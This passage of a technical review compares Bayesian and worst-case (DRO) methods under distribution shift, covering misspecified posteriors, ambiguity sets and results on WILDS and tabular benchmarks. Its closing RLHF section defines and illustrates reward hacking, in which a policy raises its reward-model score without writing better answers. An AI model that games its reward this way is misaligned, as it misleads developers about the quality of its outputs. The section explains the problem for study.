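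Wang and Aitchison correct the new images instead of changing the prior. Their method, ShiftMatch, takes a batch of new images and transforms the signals at each layer so that their means and spatial correlations match those of the training data. At the highest level of corruption, it raised accuracy by 24.6% for the sampled networks and 12.4% for ensembles, and the two then performed about equally. ShiftMatch is adaptation in the sense used earlier, because it needs a batch of similarly corrupted images from the new population.

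In the same study, however, sampled networks were better than ensembles at detecting unfamiliar images. Their confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUC of 0.874, compared with 0.788 for ensembles. A system that refers uncertain cases to a person could therefore catch more unfamiliar images with sampled networks, although this test did not include corrupted photographs.

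### A wrong likelihood

The influence of a prior usually fades as data accumulate, as long as the data bear on the parameter in question. An error in the likelihood does not fade. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews what happens when no parameter $w$ gives the true distribution $P$. Under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the parameter whose distribution is closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence:

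$$w^\dagger=\arg\min_w\ \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_w).$$

More data make the Bayesian more certain of $w^\dagger$, even if $w^\dagger$ describes the data poorly. Suppose a hospital models the length of stays as Gaussian. Nearly all patients stay five days, but for 5% of them a clerk types 105 instead of 5. The closest Gaussian has a mean of $0.95\times5+0.05\times105=10$ days, so the posterior for the mean concentrates on ten days, although nobody stays that long. This happens because the log loss grows without limit as the probability of an observed case approaches zero, which pulls the fit toward the outliers.

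The stated uncertainty can be wrong even when the estimate is right. Suppose the records are accurate, but the model takes the standard deviation of stays to be one day when it is really three. After $n$ patients, the posterior standard deviation of the mean is $1/\sqrt n$, but the estimate's standard deviation across samples is $3/\sqrt n$. A 95% interval contains the true mean only about 49% of the time, however large $n$ is.

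The posterior may also fail to settle on the closest parameter. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generate each observation by tossing a coin. On heads, $x$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and $y$ is pure noise around 0. On tails, both are exactly 0. The best prediction is 0 everywhere, and the prior gives substantial probability to a model that predicts this. The models' only false assumption is that the noise is equally large at every $x$.

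Given 100 such observations and polynomials of degree up to 50, the Bayesian average overfitted and predicted badly. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to more and more complex models. Standard Bayesian learning worked very well when Grünwald and van Ommen removed the exact points at zero, even though those points look like the easiest data.

This happens because a mixture of many complex curves can have a spread that varies with $x$, which no single model in the set allows. The mixture therefore has a better log loss than the best single model but a much worse squared error. This is not a problem for a Bayesian who cares only about log loss. Grünwald and van Ommen also say that further study is needed to determine whether real data behave like this.

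### Tempered and generalized posteriors

The simplest remedy is to trust the likelihood less. A tempered posterior raises it to a power $\eta$, the learning rate:

$$p_\eta(w\mid D)\ \propto\ p(w)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)^\eta.$$

With $\eta=1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and with $\eta=0$ the data have no effect. With a value in between, each case counts as a fraction of a case. In the hospital whose model understates the spread of stays, $\eta=1/9$ gives the mean the correct posterior variance of $9/n$.

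Grünwald and van Ommen propose SafeBayes, which sets $\eta$ according to how well the posterior from earlier observations predicts the next one. In the polynomial example, it set $\eta$ to about 0.4 and predicted very well. It did little harm when the model was right. Putting a prior on $\eta$ and inferring it with the other unknowns did not lower it enough.

But tempering leaves the center of the posterior where it was, at least in large samples. With the clerk's typing errors, the posterior still concentrates on ten days for any fixed $\eta$ above zero. Tempering also barely changes predictions once data are plentiful. For the hospital with the wrong spread, after 10,000 patients, the predicted variance of the next stay is 1.0001 with $\eta=1$ and 1.0009 with $\eta=1/9$, when the true variance is 9. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites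 a general result that the predictions converge to those of the single best-fitting parameter if $\eta$ is bounded. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) reports that, in Gaussian models, one check for choosing $\eta$, which compares the data with the model's simulated predictions, can be degenerate, so that it does not distinguish good learning rates from bad ones.

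Generalized posteriors can move the center. Over all distributions, the ordinary posterior optimizes the variational inference objective, which rewards fitting the data and staying near the prior. If we keep that objective but measure fit with a loss $\ell$ other than the log loss, the solution is proportional to $p(w)\exp\{-\eta\sum_i\ell(w,z_i)\}$. Tukey's loss, for example, stops growing once a case is far enough from the prediction. The 105-day stays then no longer pull the prediction upward, and the posterior can concentrate on five days.

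Jewson notes two drawbacks. Many of these losses extract somewhat less information from each case when the original model was correct, and a loss has no natural scale. Doubling it leaves the best parameter unchanged but roughly halves the posterior variance, so the user must calibrate $\eta$ separately. Both remedies also concern the population that produced the data, so a generalized posterior may describe last year's stays very well without indicating how next year's will differ.

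### Worst-case error can rank classifiers by average error

A DRO guarantee can hold and still make no difference to the choice of model. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove this for reweighting balls and the 0-1 loss. As long as a classifier's worst-case error rate is below 1, it beats another classifier on worst-case error exactly when it beats it on ordinary error. The idea of the proof is as follows:

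1. The adversary sees only two kinds of case, those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong.
2. Replacing the weights of all the wrong cases with their average leaves the error rate unchanged. Because $\varphi$ is convex, it also doesn't increase the divergence. The same holds for the right cases.
3. The adversary therefore needs only two weights, and the best choice of these depends on the share $e$ of wrong cases but not on which cases they are.
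4. A higher $e$ allows the adversary to reach a higher error rate, until that rate hits 1.

For the chi-square ball, the result follows from the earlier variance formula. The variance of a 0-1 loss is $e(1-e)$, so the worst-case error is $e+\sqrt{\varepsilon e(1-e)}$. This error rises with $e$ until $e=1/(1+\varepsilon)$, where it reaches 1.

Classifier A is wrong about every patient in a group that makes up 10% of patients and right about everyone else. Classifier B is wrong about 11% of patients in every group. The table uses a chi-square radius of 0.5, first with an adversary who can choose any weights within that radius and then with one who can change only the groups' shares.

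| Classifier | Average error | Worst case, any reweighting | Worst case, group shares only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| B | 11% | 33.1% | 11% |

The unrestricted adversary makes B look worse by collecting its scattered mistakes into one population. DRO then selects A, which fails an entire group.

This theorem doesn't describe training exactly, because developers train classifiers with smooth losses such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, DRO with the usual smooth losses still has a solution that makes the best decisions for the training distribution. With finite data and a classifier that outputs a single numerical score, any DRO solution is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which puts more weight on cases whose loss is already high.

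Regression is different because losses take many values. The four patients in the earlier chi-square example have the same average loss as four patients with losses of 0.4 each, but a higher worst case. People also usually judge a regression by the loss they trained it with, so they want robustness in that loss.

To restore the difference for classifiers, Hu and colleagues let the adversary change only the shares of categories that the user names, within a divergence ball. Unlike group DRO, this limits how far the shares can move. They tested linear classifiers on a census dataset, with the classes as categories and a radius of 0.5:

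| Training method | Ordinary error | Worst-case error over class shares |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3% | 30.4% |
| DRO, any reweighting | 15.4% | 30.4% |
| DRO, class shares only | 18.7% | 19.1% |

The restricted version also had clearly lower worst-case error than ERM on six of the seven other datasets. The exception was a dataset of satellite images. The comparison favors the restricted version because the tests measured the same shift it was trained for. The theorem does not apply to Wasserstein balls, where the worst-case error depends on how close each patient is to the decision boundary.

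### Outliers and populations outside the ball

The steeper loss makes DRO sensitive to bad data. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 99 have the same diagnosis, but a clerk entered the wrong diagnosis for the other patient. Under the log loss, ERM gives the common diagnosis a probability of 99%. A chi-square adversary with a radius of 0.5 raises the mislabeled patient's weight from 1% to 8%, so DRO gives the common diagnosis a probability of only 92%.

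The extra caution is justified if the odd patient belongs to a real minority that is about to grow, but a high loss alone is not enough to distinguish such a patient from a typing error. DRO gives high-loss points more weight, as if they came from a neglected group, while a generalized posterior with Tukey's loss limits their influence, as if they were mistakes. Hu and colleagues suspect that unrestricted DRO did worse than ERM on many of their datasets because of this sensitivity to outliers, and they advise removing outliers before using DRO for regression.

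The ambiguity set can also be built to allow for corrupt records. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 method by Nietert and colleagues that lets the center of a Wasserstein ball vary within a total variation neighborhood of the data. The set can then contain the clean distribution even if some records are corrupt, but the adversary has more distributions to choose from.

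When the new population lies outside the ball, the inclusion guarantee no longer holds. For a Wasserstein ball, the true risk then exceeds the worst-case risk by at most $L$ times the difference between the true distance and the radius, where $L$ again limits how fast the loss can change. With $L=2$, a radius of 0.10 and a true distance of 0.15, the excess is at most 0.10. A chi-square or Kullback-Leibler ball gives no such limit on its own, because it places no constraint on inputs that are missing from the data.

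The two types of ball also differ in their effect on model weights that the training data do not constrain. In a linear model with Euclidean distance, the Wasserstein penalty pushes those weights to zero, just as ordinary regularized training does. For a neural network, the approximate penalty applies to the slope of the loss in every input direction, including those in which the training data never vary. Reweighting the training examples does not constrain these directions, because the corners of the MNIST digits are black however the examples are weighted. A Wasserstein set of the wrong size can therefore degrade less under corruption than an exact posterior with the wrong prior, but only if $L$ is small, and for neural networks it can be very large.

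### Narrowing the set with knowledge

*Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (Sutter, Krause and Kuhn) calls learning under an arbitrary and unknown shift "hopeless" in general. The remedy is to use whatever the user knows about the shift, such as which part of the distribution can change.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, assume that only the distribution of inputs can change. The adversary may choose any subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha_0$ of the population, but it can select only by inputs, so what counts is the expected loss at each input. Suppose 90% of patients are of a type whose loss is 0 or 1 with equal chance, whatever the model does, and the other 10% have a loss of 0.8 that a better model could reduce. With $\alpha_0=10\%$, an adversary who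 can select individual outcomes picks patients of the first type whose loss is 1, and improving the model for the second type would not lower that worst-case loss. An adversary who can select only by inputs gets an expected loss of just 0.5 from the first type, so it chooses the second, and training then focuses on reducing the second type's loss.

The expected loss at an input can rarely be observed, because most patients are unique. Where human annotators supply the labels, Duchi and colleagues suggest collecting several for the same input. Otherwise, they assume that the expected loss changes smoothly with the input. Their guarantee improves only slowly with more data when there are many input variables, although the method did better in their experiments than this suggests. The assumption can also be false. In predicting reoffending, for example, unrecorded differences in income can change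 $P(y\mid x)$ between groups. They therefore extend the method to allow for limited changes of this sort.

Sutter and colleagues use known averages of the new population to adjust the training distribution. In their example, a heart disease study includes too many elderly men, but the developer knows that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45. They choose the distribution that satisfies this constraint and is closest to the training data in Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the training patients are aged 30, 50 and 70 in equal numbers, the closest distribution has an average age of 45, with 46.6% of patients aged 30, 31.8% aged 50 and 21.6% aged 70. They then place a Kullback-Leibler ambiguity set around the adjusted distribution to cover sampling error.

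As the sample grows, the probability that the chosen model's risk exceeds the resulting bound falls exponentially. But this guarantee only holds for the adjusted distribution. If the general population also smokes less than the patients in the study, and the developer hasn't included smoking among the known averages, the true risk may still exceed the bound.

Combining several imperfect data sources can narrow the set further. Şen and colleagues consider a small hospital with a few records of its own and many from a large academic center with different patients. They build one ambiguity set per source and keep only the distributions in every set. Each set's shape can match the flaw in its source: a total variation ball for outliers, a Wasserstein ball for a shifted population, and a stricter Wasserstein ball, which limits how far every case can move, for bounded measurement noise.

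For instance, if local data allow infection rates from 0.10 to 0.40 and the center's data allow rates from 0.05 to 0.25, the intersection runs from 0.10 to 0.25. Under squared loss, the worst-case answer falls from 0.40 to 0.25. The intersection contains the true rate only if both original sets do. If each does with probability 95%, the intersection is only guaranteed to contain it with probability at least 90%, unless the user knows more about how the errors are related.

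Computation is another obstacle. For one common type of Wasserstein ball, even deciding whether the sets overlap is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Şen and colleagues therefore minimize an upper bound on the worst case that they can compute separately for each set, subject to a few linking constraints. When they trained a neural network classifier from noisy averages and histograms, this method roughly halved the excess loss compared with using a single set.

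### Choosing a radius for an unknown shift

All of these sets still need a size. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing it by its price. For small chi-square radii, their worst-case risk over category shares is

$$R+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,S,$$

where $R$ is the ordinary risk and $S$ is the standard deviation of the risk across categories. Cross-validation can estimate both terms at each candidate radius. The user then raises the radius for as long as the fall in $S$ seems worth the rise in $R$. This makes the trade-off visible but gives no information about how large the next shift will be.

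Past shifts provide some evidence for choosing the radius of the ambiguity set. Suppose a developer measures the distance from the training hospital to each of nine others and uses the largest as the radius. If the next hospital comes from the same population as the nine, the chance that it is further away than all of them is at most 1/10, so the ball around the training hospital includes it with probability at least 90%. A 95% guarantee requires 19 hospitals instead of nine.

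The developer has to estimate each distance from samples. Two samples from identical hospitals lie some distance apart, especially when each record has many variables, so the radius tends to be too large. Şen and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Han, for use when no data from the new population exist, that estimates both the center and the radius of a Wasserstein ball from several sources.

A radius based on past shifts relies on the same assumption as the hierarchical Bayesian model, so both can fail if the first nine hospitals are all general and the tenth treats only children.

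## Results on real shifts in trained networks

Researchers can also use records of past shifts to test the methods. They train several models on an old population and check whether any method beats well-tuned ordinary training on a new one. Worst-case methods usually have not, except when the groups were known in advance and only their shares changed. Ensembles have done better on images, but most of the evidence on ensembles and worst-case methods comes from separate studies.

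### Ten datasets with real shifts

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets whose training and test data come from different real sources, such as hospitals, cameras, countries or reviewers. It includes only datasets on which ERM lost a lot of accuracy, so it provides no evidence on how often real shifts do harm.

A lower score in a new population can mean that the shift hurt the model or that the new population is harder to predict. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues therefore compared a model trained on old data with one trained on a mixture of old and new data, testing both on the new population. The difference in their scores is an estimate of regret. On satellite images, the model trained on earlier years correctly classified 32.3% of later images in the worst-performing region, while the one trained on the mixture correctly classified 48.6%.

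Koh and colleagues also examined records of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Performance differed greatly between racial groups, but training models on the worst-served groups did not reduce the difference. They suspect that the data for those groups are noisier, and they left the dataset out. Group DRO would concentrate on such groups without being able to help them, as in the earlier discussion of regret.

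The table shows ERM and group DRO on seven of the datasets. (Macro F1 is a score that gives every animal species equal weight. In the last two rows, the score without shift is the average over all users or comments.)

| Task | What changes | Measure | ERM, no shift | ERM, shifted | Group DRO, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photos | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
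| Tumors in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batch | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Wealth from satellite images | Country | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Land use from satellite images | Year | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| Star ratings of reviews | Reviewer | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
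| Toxic online comments | Share of each demographic | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |

Group DRO scored below ERM on nine of the ten datasets, but some of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. Koh and colleagues also tried two methods designed to make a network treat all its training sources alike, but these did no better overall.

The exception was the comments dataset, the only one where every test group also appears in training. Group DRO's guarantee therefore applied there, but not, for example, at the new hospital in the tumor dataset. Even on the comments, much of the gain may have come from simple reweighting. The other two methods reached 65.6% and 66.3%, and Koh and colleagues attribute these results to both methods sampling comments about minority groups more often.

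These results are several years old, and later entries on the public leaderboard have beaten some of them. They also depend on tuning. Koh and colleagues chose each method's settings, and when to stop training, using labeled data from another shifted population, such as a further set of cameras. They tuned ERM the same way, so the comparison is fair, but a hospital with no labeled data from elsewhere could not tune its model this way.

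### When the groups are known

The best results for group DRO come from the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, who tested networks on the same groups they had trained on. Besides the CelebA photographs, they used two other datasets:

- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land.
- MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often signal a contradiction. The smallest group, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, contains such a word even though one sentence follows from the other.

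The table gives worst-group accuracy on new data, in percent. Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on the weights | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
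| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training, both methods classified nearly all the training photographs of blond men correctly but only 41.1% of new ones. The near-perfect fit left group DRO with almost no training error to reduce.

A strong enough penalty (1,000 times the usual one on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds) prevents the network from fitting every training example. Under ERM, the resulting errors are concentrated in the small groups, because these contribute little to the average loss. On Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7% under ERM but only to 97.5% under group DRO. The penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's training performance carries over to new images. Early stopping has much the same effect.

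Regularization therefore hurts ERM and helps group DRO, and a fair comparison has to tune each of them separately. Sagawa and colleagues did this too, and they added a baseline that draws training cases from every group equally often:

| Dataset | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Equal sampling, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
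| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Accuracy on the worst group improves substantially, while average accuracy falls slightly. On the two image datasets, equal sampling alone provides most of the gain. On MultiNLI, equal sampling does worse than ERM because it overemphasizes a rare group, and only group DRO improves on ERM.

The tuning again needs group labels, since Sagawa and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest. The test shift is also exactly the one group DRO guards against. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests a harder case, in which the mix of species within the Waterbirds minority group also changes. Worst-group accuracy then fell notably for most existing robust methods, and by about 35% for one.

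Group labels still seem to help more than an uncertainty ball around the distribution of the whole dataset. In a test with an environmental shift, *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 8% for ERM, 3% for standard DRO and 56% for group DRO. A new method that also allows for uncertainty about each group's own distribution reached 61%.

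### Why reweighting can end where ordinary training does

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical explanation for the identical results on CelebA. It studies every algorithm that assigns a weight to each training case, possibly a new one at each step, and then lowers the weighted loss. These include group DRO and DRO with reweighting balls.

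Their argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training cases. With step size $\eta$ and weights $q_i^{(t)}$, gradient descent updates the model by

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\big(\theta^{(t)\top}x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i.$$

1. Every step adds multiples of the training inputs $x_i$ to $\theta$. The weights affect only the size of these multiples.
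2. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination of them, added to the starting point, fits all the training cases.
3. If the training error goes to zero, $\theta$ must therefore converge to that one solution, whatever the weights were.

For example, suppose two patients have three features each, $x_1=(1,0,1)$ with outcome 1 and $x_2=(0,1,1)$ with outcome 0. Training that starts from zero can only reach combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the only combination that fits both patients is $\theta=(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. If the second patient gets 100 times the weight, training takes a different path but still ends at this $\theta$. The model $(1,0,0)$ also fits both patients, but training can't reach it under any choice of weights.

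Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model on six images of digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, equal group weighting and group DRO all converged to the same model.

A very wide neural network behaves almost like a linear model in its parameters, so the result carries over approximately. For squared loss, the difference between the predictions of a reweighted network and those of an ERM network shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power $-1/4$. If a penalty on the weights is weak enough that the training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, the predictions of a very wide network differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most a multiple of $\sqrt\epsilon$. This agrees with the finding by Sagawa and colleagues that the penalty helps only when it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data.

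The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the parameters grow without limit. For linear models, their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training case. This classifier doesn't depend on the weights either.

The theorems for training without a penalty assume that the weights settle at positive values, the step size is small, and training continues for a very long time. Real networks can depart from these conditions. With standard training on Waterbirds, for instance, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ERM, although both networks fitted all the training images.

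The theory also can't fully explain the WILDS results, because Koh and colleagues used early stopping. Zhai and colleagues take those results as evidence that early stopping isn't a general remedy. But on most of these datasets the new population was not a mixture of the training groups, so group DRO could have failed even if the weights had taken full effect.

The theorems don't cover Wasserstein DRO or adversarial training, because these methods change the inputs as well as the weights on the training examples. Since the final classifier depends on the training inputs and the initial parameters, Zhai and colleagues suggest collecting more data or starting from a better pretrained network. Another option is to replace the logistic loss with one for which the example weights do affect the final classifier.

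### Bayesian methods on the same datasets

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested Bayesian methods on six WILDS datasets, all those in the table above except the tumor slides. They followed the WILDS rules for training and evaluation, so their scores are comparable with the leaderboard. None of their models used the labels for camera, country or demographic group.

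The tumor slides were left out because much of the performance drop on them came from batch normalization, a common network layer that rescales signals using averages from the training data. Some of the drop between hospitals in WILDS may therefore come from a design choice that a developer could change without a robust or Bayesian method.

On the four image datasets, ensembles were more accurate than single networks, even those with a Bayesian approximation around one peak of the posterior. Combining ensembles with these approximations, for example by training several networks that each use Monte Carlo dropout, helped only slightly more. On all but the cell images, the Bayesian methods were competitive with the best entries on the leaderboard. Most forms of variational inference did much worse than the other methods on the cell images, and the Laplace approximation lost accuracy on the cell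 and land-use images.

On the wealth-mapping task, a deep ensemble trained by Seligmann and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.52, while the best leaderboard entry had 0.53, a difference well within the margin of error. The original study reported 0.45 for ERM and 0.39 for group DRO. Averaging cannot account for most of the ensemble's improvement over those results, because Seligmann and colleagues' single networks were nearly as good as the ensemble.

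The results were different for text. Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, on the comments and the reviews. Ensembles were no more accurate than single models. The most accurate method on both datasets was a version of variational inference that treats only the last layers as uncertain.

Seligmann and colleagues suspect that ensembles failed because all the members started from the same pretrained weights and ended near the same peak of the posterior. This is probably only part of the explanation, because most of their image ensembles also started from a single pretrained network, with only the last layers initialized differently, and still helped. The advantage of variational inference is also hard to explain. On the comments, weakening the penalty on the ordinary model's weights improved that model but did not close the gap with variational inference.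 On the reviews, other Bayesian methods restricted to the last layer did not match variational inference. Both text experiments used the same small model, so larger models may behave differently.

The success of ensembles on images does not show that the exact posterior is a good guide under shift. On CIFAR-10, Seligmann and colleagues compared each method's predictions with those of networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the same samples that did so badly on pixelated photographs. Several methods that describe a single peak came closer to the sampled predictions than deep ensembles did. (Critics doubt that these samples represent the posterior well, because separate sampling runs disagreed with each other.)

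### Accuracy and calibration can move apart

Calibration needs its own measurement, because a method can improve accuracy while making the stated confidence less reliable. Seligmann and colleagues sort the predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and compute a signed calibration error over all $N$ cases:

$$\text{sECE}=\sum_{m=1}^M\frac{|B_m|}{N}\big(\text{accuracy in }B_m-\text{average confidence in }B_m\big).$$

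The sum equals the overall accuracy minus the average confidence, so a model that is 90% confident on average and right 70% of the time scores −0.20. A negative value means overconfidence. Overconfidence on some cases can cancel underconfidence on others, but Seligmann and colleagues found that this rarely mattered in practice. They also report the usual unsigned error.

Averaging the predictions of several networks never raises confidence above the members' average, because the highest probability in the averaged prediction can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities. If one network gives pneumonia a 90% probability and another gives it 30%, the second is 70% confident that the patient doesn't have pneumonia. Their average confidence is 80%, but the ensemble's is only 60%. This reduction helps when the members are overconfident, as networks usually are under shift, but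 it makes the ensemble underconfident when they are already well calibrated. Seligmann and colleagues observed both effects on the WILDS datasets. On the reviews dataset, they found that variational inference was the most accurate method but also significantly more overconfident than ordinary training.

Earlier studies also conflict on whether ensembles improve calibration, according to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). Even when ensembles outperform other methods, their confidence can be very inaccurate. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), deep ensembles had the best accuracy and calibration of four methods on CIFAR-10. But their accuracy fell from 95.2% on the original photographs to 57.5% on the most heavily corrupted ones, and their calibration error rose from 0.7% to 20.6%. With calibration error that large, a rule that refers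 cases to a doctor when confidence is below 90% would not work as intended.

In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) found that large ensembles of ordinary networks consistently beat ensembles of Bayesian networks on familiar data, but the Bayesian ensembles did better on measures for unfamiliar data.

### Shifts in tabular data

Hospitals, banks and governments keep much of their data in tables, where methods based on decision trees are competitive with neural networks. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, ran 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Under shift, the best ordinary tree model lost between 1 percentage point of accuracy, when predicting incomes in a new region of the US, and 34 points, when predicting students' answers at new schools.

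No method consistently beat ordinary boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The methods tested included DRO with a chi-square ball, DRO focused on the highest losses, and group DRO. Robust methods tended to have smaller performance gaps between familiar and new data, but only because they did worse on the familiar data.

This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the robust methods all used a simple neural network, so they may have done worse than boosted trees because of the network rather than the objective. However, Gardner and colleagues tried a few robust objectives with better networks and saw no qualitative change. Second, they tuned every method on unshifted data. Robustness usually lowers accuracy somewhat on such data, so this tuning tends to select a small radius. DRO might do better if a developer could tune it on shifted data.

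Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined which kind of shift causes the losses. They split each loss of accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation $P(y\mid x)$. They compare the relations only at inputs that occur in both populations, using a shared distribution with density

$$s(x)\ \propto\ \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

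where $p$ and $q$ are the input densities in the old and new populations. Comparing the model's accuracy under the old and new relations on these shared inputs isolates the effect of the changed relation.

Among 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome explained over half of the loss in 87.2% of cases. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main reason. An income model trained in California was right 81.7% of the time there and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. Adding a column for how well people speak English raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7% and reduced the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1.

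In a comparison of 22 methods on seven selected shifts, the ranking changed from one shift to another, and DRO's results depended heavily on its settings. When the relation between inputs and labels changes, a model may have to do worse in the old population to do well in the new one, and one can't tell from old data how the relation will change. A small amount of labeled data from the new population helped considerably.

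The two tabular studies seem to disagree about the cause of the losses. Gardner and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy correlated at about 0.7 with the change in how common each outcome was, and had no clear relationship with their measure of concept shift. The disagreement may be partly because the studies define the shifts differently. Suppose 80% of infected patients have a fever and 20% of other patients do. If the infection rate rises from 10% to 40%, the probability that a patient with a fever is infected rises from 31% to 73%. This is pure label shift, but the method used by Liu and colleagues would count at least part of its effect as a change in $P(y\mid x)$. The studies also used different tasks.

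Studies also differ on whether the best model for familiar data is still the best after a shift. Gardner and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on familiar and new data, pooled over all tasks and methods. Some of this correlation may arise only because easy tasks are easy in both populations. Liu and colleagues examined natural shifts individually and found that accuracy on familiar data explained between 4% and 75% of the variation in accuracy on new data. It generally explained less when the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed more.

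### Few studies compare the two families directly

Few evaluations appear to run Bayesian and worst-case methods on the same real shifts, even in 2025 and 2026. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) combines the two approaches by training an ensemble with an objective similar to group DRO. Otherwise, the closest thing to a comparison is between the results of Seligmann and colleagues and the WILDS leaderboard, although different teams trained the models.

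The comparison is also uneven because Group DRO had labels for the training groups, while the Bayesian networks did not. Those networks averaged over weights that could explain the training data, but they had no model of how a new country or camera might differ. A hierarchical model that estimates the variation between hospitals, or a prior that accounts for shift, would be a better test of Bayesian methods, but none of these benchmarks includes either.

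The families also favor different measures. Papers on group DRO report worst-group accuracy, while papers on Bayesian neural networks report calibration and log loss. On CelebA, ERM's average accuracy is 2 points higher than group DRO's but its worst-group accuracy is 41 points lower, so the ranking depends on the measure. A study that reports only one family's measures cannot show what a user would give up by choosing that family's method.

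The number of test populations is also often small. The tumor dataset has 455,954 images but only five hospitals, one of which supplies the test images. Suppose one method is 3 points more accurate than another on average over hospitals, and the difference has a standard deviation of 5 points across hospitals. If the differences are roughly Gaussian, the better method would score lower at a single test hospital 27% of the time, however many images that hospital supplied. With ten test hospitals, it would have the lower average only 3% of the time.

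## Bayesian and worst-case methods in language model training

When developers train a language model on human preferences, the training itself causes part of the distribution shift, whereas in the benchmarks above the shift came from a new source of data, such as another hospital or camera.

### A shift that training creates

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one.
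2. A developer fits a reward model, a network that gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer, with $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$:

$$\Pr(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

3. The developer trains the language model, called the policy $\pi$ in this setting, to write responses with high scores. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps it near its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

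$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

People compare responses that the starting model tends to write, and step 3 then moves the policy away from those responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalization gap as the resulting difference in how well the reward model predicts preferences. For example, a reward model may learn that people prefer longer answers, and the policy may write answers longer than any that people compared. A policy that raises its reward-model score without writing better answers is reward hacking.

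This is an unusually harmful covariate shift because optimization favors the responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose 512 responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The top-scoring response is then overrated by about 3 points, even though the average error is zero.

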